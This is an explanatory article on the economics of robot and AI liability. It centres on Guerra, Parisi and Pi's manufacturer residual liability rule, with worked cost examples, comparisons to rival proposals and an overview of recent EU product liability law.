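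Some scholars would go further and make robots legal persons, able to own assets and owe damages as companies do. The European Parliament proposed a form of "electronic personhood" in 2017. Guerra and colleagues were cautious about this because a robot has no wealth or freedom of its own to lose, so the threat of damages would not deter it. They thought money set aside for a robot's accidents could help compensate victims, especially once machines learn behaviour that their manufacturers could not foresee. The money could come from a bond or a share of the robot's earnings, with the manufacturer or operator covering larger claims. They noted that this would not necessarily require legal personhood.

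### Who pays under the rule

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability, or MRL. Negligent operators and victims bear the loss, and the manufacturer bears it when neither was negligent, even if the robot had no defect. The rule has three versions, which differ only when both the operator and the victim were negligent.

| Operator | Victim | Who bears the loss |
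|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | Manufacturer |
| Negligent | Careful | Operator |
| Careful | Negligent | Victim |
| Negligent | Negligent | Operator (simple negligence), victim (contributory negligence) or both in proportion to fault (comparative negligence) |

An operator might be negligent by using a medical robot on the wrong patient, skipping maintenance, altering the software or ignoring the robot's alerts. The rule covers harm caused by the robot's own decisions. It applies when a surgical robot cuts out healthy tissue because its software classified the tissue as a tumour, but not when a self-driving car's brakes fail, because the same thing could have happened with a person driving.

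MRL has a similar name to Hay and Spier's "residual-manufacturer liability", and the two are easily confused. Under Hay and Spier's rule, the manufacturer pays what a user cannot afford to pay. Under MRL, the manufacturer pays because nobody was negligent.

### Care and research

Guerra and colleagues write the cost to society as

$$\frac{wz}{r}\,pL + wx + zy + r.$$

Here $w$ is how much the operator uses the robot, and $z$ is how much the victim does the activity that brings them near it. The operator spends $x$ on care per use, and the victim spends $y$ per unit of activity. $L$ is the loss if an accident happens, and $p$ measures the risk, which falls as either person takes more care. The manufacturer spends $r$ on the robot, including safety research, and doubling $r$ halves the expected harm. Research is a durable precaution, so $r$ is not multiplied by how often anyone uses the robot.

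Operators and victims both have a reason to take due care, as they do under an ordinary negligence rule. This is true whichever version of the rule a court uses, because if each expects the other to be careful, neither expects the case in the last row of the table.

To see how the manufacturer responds, suppose both people take due care and $w = 100$, $z = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and $L$ is €1,000,000. The expected harm is then €1,000,000 divided by $r$.

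| Research spending | Expected liability | Total | Expected liability per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | €2,000 | €2,500 | €20 |
| €1,000 | €1,000 | €2,000 | €10 |
| €2,000 | €500 | €2,500 | €5 |

The manufacturer pays for both research and accidents, so it spends €1,000 on research. This is also best for society, because the last euro spent prevents exactly one euro of harm:

$$\frac{wz}{r^2}\,pL = 1.$$

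A court could hardly reach the same result by ruling that a manufacturer had done too little research, because it would need to know what further research would cost and achieve. Under MRL, the court doesn't need that information, and buyers don't need to know anything about safety. A careful operator never pays damages, so they have no reason to pay more for a safer robot, but manufacturers that waste money on accidents have to charge more.

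Guerra and colleagues conclude that safer robots will be cheaper. In the example this is true only up to €1,000 of research, after which more safety costs more than it saves. Their formula for the competitive price, $wzpL/r^2$, is also hard to accept, because it gives a price of €1 in the example, while the manufacturer's costs are €2,000. The argument makes more sense if the price has to cover both research and liability.

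### Usage, upgrades and evidence

Under MRL, a careful operator pays nothing for accidents and so will use the robot too much. In the example, each use adds €10 of expected harm. The manufacturer can solve this by recording usage and charging €10 per use, so that the operator uses the robot only for tasks worth the risk. Guerra and colleagues call this percolation, because the manufacturer's liability reaches the operator through the price.

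The manufacturer still has a reason to do research, since customers will compare fees as well as prices. Percolation would be harder if operators bore the residual loss, because they would have to reward manufacturers for safety they cannot easily observe, whereas a manufacturer can count how often its robots are used.

Potential victims often have no contract with anyone involved, so nobody can charge a pedestrian, for example, for walking near delivery robots. A passenger in a robot taxi is an exception, because the fare can include the fee. Where victims can't be charged, their activity stays too high, as Shavell's activity-level theorem predicts. Guerra and colleagues accept this limitation and call their rule second-best. They assume that research and operators' usage matter more than victims' activity, and they allow that another rule may be better where that assumption is wrong.

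The heaviest users should be the first to buy safer robots, because a safer robot needs less human care per use. If a new model costs €50 more and saves effort worth €1 per use, it is worth buying only for someone who will use it more than 50 times. For robots already in use, manufacturers could reduce their liability by offering free upgrades or leasing robots instead of selling them. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, courts could treat using an obsolete robot as negligence, or inspectors could withdraw the robot's certification.

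MRL also gives the manufacturer more reason to look for evidence that the operator was negligent, because proof of negligence frees it from paying. Victims have less reason to look, since they can get compensation without that proof. The manufacturer can fit a black box to a car or a decision log to a surgical robot, and Guerra and colleagues expect this recording to make operators more careful.

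The proposal also gives control of the evidence to the manufacturer, which benefits when someone else is blamed. In the example, if courts wrongly blamed a careful operator or victim in 36% of accidents, the manufacturer would cut its research spending from €1,000 to €800. Guerra and her colleagues leave the problem of imperfect information about care to future research.

### What changed after 2015

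In 2015, Guerra and Pi argued that it makes no difference whether the manufacturer or the operator pays, but their argument holds only if buyers know how dangerous each robot is. In 2021, Guerra and colleagues assumed that buyers cannot tell how dangerous a robot is when they choose one, so who pays affects how much research manufacturers do.

The result for full automation changed even more. In the 2015 model, victims bore every loss from a fully automated machine. Under MRL, the manufacturer pays instead, unless the victim was negligent. If victims also rely on fully automated machines, as in a world with only self-driving cars, their care no longer matters and the manufacturer is strictly liable for all losses. *Liability for robots II* doesn't cite the 2015 paper or explain the change.

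### Shavell's and Talley's alternatives

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) argued that manufacturers should be strictly liable but should pay the state instead of the victims. In his model, every car drives itself and every accident involves two cars. Suppose a crash costs two people, A and B, $25,000 each, or $50,000 in total. Under ordinary strict liability, A's manufacturer pays B $25,000 and recovers the money from A through a mileage fee. B's manufacturer compensates A for A's own loss, so the crash costs A only $25,000. A would bear the same cost if nobody were liable, and therefore travels too much and demands too little safety. If the manufacturers pay the state, A bears the $25,000 loss as well as the fee, so A takes the full $50,000 into account.

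Guerra and colleagues reply that victims should get compensation, and that people who will receive nothing have no reason to sue. Both points are fair, but they don't address Shavell's main result. MRL leads to the right amount of research in the example with one robot and one bystander, where one manufacturer bears the whole loss. When two self-driving cars from different manufacturers collide, each manufacturer bears only part of it. If all cars were self-driving, MRL would become the ordinary strict liability that Shavell found no better than no liability.

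In *Automatorts* (2019), Talley studied the period when self-driving cars share the road with people. He found that negligence could still work if courts judged how the manufacturer designed the software, since it makes little sense to ask whether an algorithm took care in the moment. Guerra and colleagues consider MRL simpler and more practicable. The disagreement is small, because Talley also found that strict product liability works if the manufacturer can use the victim's negligence as a defense, a rule close to MRL.

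MRL spares courts from judging the machine, which may be an advantage. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich found that 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for an identical accident. But this bias might also make judges too reluctant to find the operator negligent when the manufacturer would otherwise pay.

Talley's work suggests a more serious problem, which is that strict liability can discourage people from switching to self-driving cars. In the earlier driving example, a careful trip costs the driver €3 in effort and leaves the pedestrian with €4 of expected harm. Suppose a self-driving car can make the trip for €2 and causes only €2 of expected harm. Switching would save society €3 a trip. But under MRL the passenger pays €4, half of it the fee for expected harm, while a careful driver of an ordinary car under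 a negligence rule bears only the €3 of effort, so people have a reason to keep driving the more dangerous car.

In 2015, Guerra and Pi raised much the same objection to legal limits on how much people could use a new machine. The adoption result in the 2021 model doesn't answer that objection, because the result concerns people who already own robots. In the first companion paper, Guerra and colleagues suggest tax breaks, insurance discounts and mandatory adoption, and MRL would probably need similar measures while human drivers remain under a negligence rule.

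### Later responses and the limits of the model

Guerra, Parisi, Pi and Levi Seidel combined the two papers in *Robotic Torts* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on human–robot interaction. In *Liability or No Liability?* (2023), Parisi extended the idea beyond robots, proposing that whoever controls a dangerous environment should pay for accidents in which neither the injurer nor the victim was negligent. A toll-road company, for example, would pay for such accidents on its road and could recover the cost through a charge per mile.

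Other economists have changed some of the assumptions behind MRL. The most doubtful assumption is probably perfect competition, because research is a fixed cost that favours large manufacturers. If one manufacturer in the earlier example served 100 operators, its lowest possible cost would be €200 per operator, from €10,000 of research and €10,000 of expected liability. A manufacturer with 10,000 operators could reduce that to €20 each. Small manufacturers would struggle to survive, and those left in the market might not have to pass on their savings.

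Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a monopolist whose robots sometimes drive themselves and sometimes need a human driver. In their model, every combination of negligence and strict liability for the manufacturer and the user led to the right amount of care, but the monopolist could still spend too much or too little on research. They did not test MRL, but their results suggest that liability law alone cannot correct for a lack of competition.

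MRL also depends on a human operator whose care a court can check. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) considered a user, such as a doctor, who must think about an AI system's prediction before acting on it. A court cannot observe how hard the doctor thought, so it cannot apply a negligence rule. Obidzinski and Oytana found that the user should bear all the liability, but that it can be better for the manufacturer to bear part of it if users overestimate the system's accuracy. Unbiased users in their model, unlike the operators in the MRL model, know how accurate the system is and will pay for accuracy.

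De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, came closer to MRL. In their model, users cannot see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, but they can check the AI's output at a cost. Being liable encourages users to check and developers to invest in accuracy. One rule they studied makes the developer liable only if the user checked the output. This rule made user liability the best option in fewer situations, but courts would need to be able to verify that users had checked. Once the technology is accurate enough, checking is no longer worthwhile, and it is better to make the developer liable whether or not the user checked.

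Manufacturers and operators may also be unable to pay damages. If the manufacturer in the original example had only €250,000 to lose, it would ignore the rest of the €1,000,000 loss and spend €500 on research instead of €1,000. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged less for safer robots. An operator who cannot afford damages also has less reason to be careful, even though Guerra and colleagues say that the efficiency of their rule doesn't depend on the operator's wealth. Someone injured by a negligent, penniless operator gets nothing under MRL, because the manufacturer owes nothing. Hay and Spier's rule would cover that victim.

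No country had adopted MRL when Guerra and colleagues proposed it. They described its effects as theoretical conjectures that needed to be tested with experiments and other evidence.

### European law and Guerra's later work on AI

European Union law is moving towards more liability for manufacturers, but it does not go as far as MRL. The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, extends strict liability for defective products to software and AI systems. It also makes claims easier for injured people to prove, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the online guide *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*.

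Under the directive, however, the manufacturer is still liable only if the robot was defective. If a robot fails in a situation that its makers could not reasonably have foreseen, a court may decide that it was not defective, and the victim would get nothing, whereas under MRL the manufacturer would pay. In practice the difference will depend on how broadly courts interpret "defect", since a court that counted most design limitations as defects would reach nearly the same results as MRL.

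The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have presumed fault to make it easier to hold operators of AI systems liable. It still would not have covered accidents in which nobody was at fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

Guerra's more recent work on AI is about behaviour more than liability. As of July 2026, the University of Bologna's list of her publications included nothing on robot liability after *Robotic Torts*. In November 2025 she announced a special issue of the *Journal of Economic Psychology* that she is editing with Shay Lavie of Tel Aviv University and Giulia Andrighetto of Italy's National Research Council. Guerra's *Call for Papers in JoEP* (2025) set a deadline of 30 April 2026. The editors asked for work, including experiments, on how algorithms, language models and robots affect human judgment, trust, fairness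 and cooperation.
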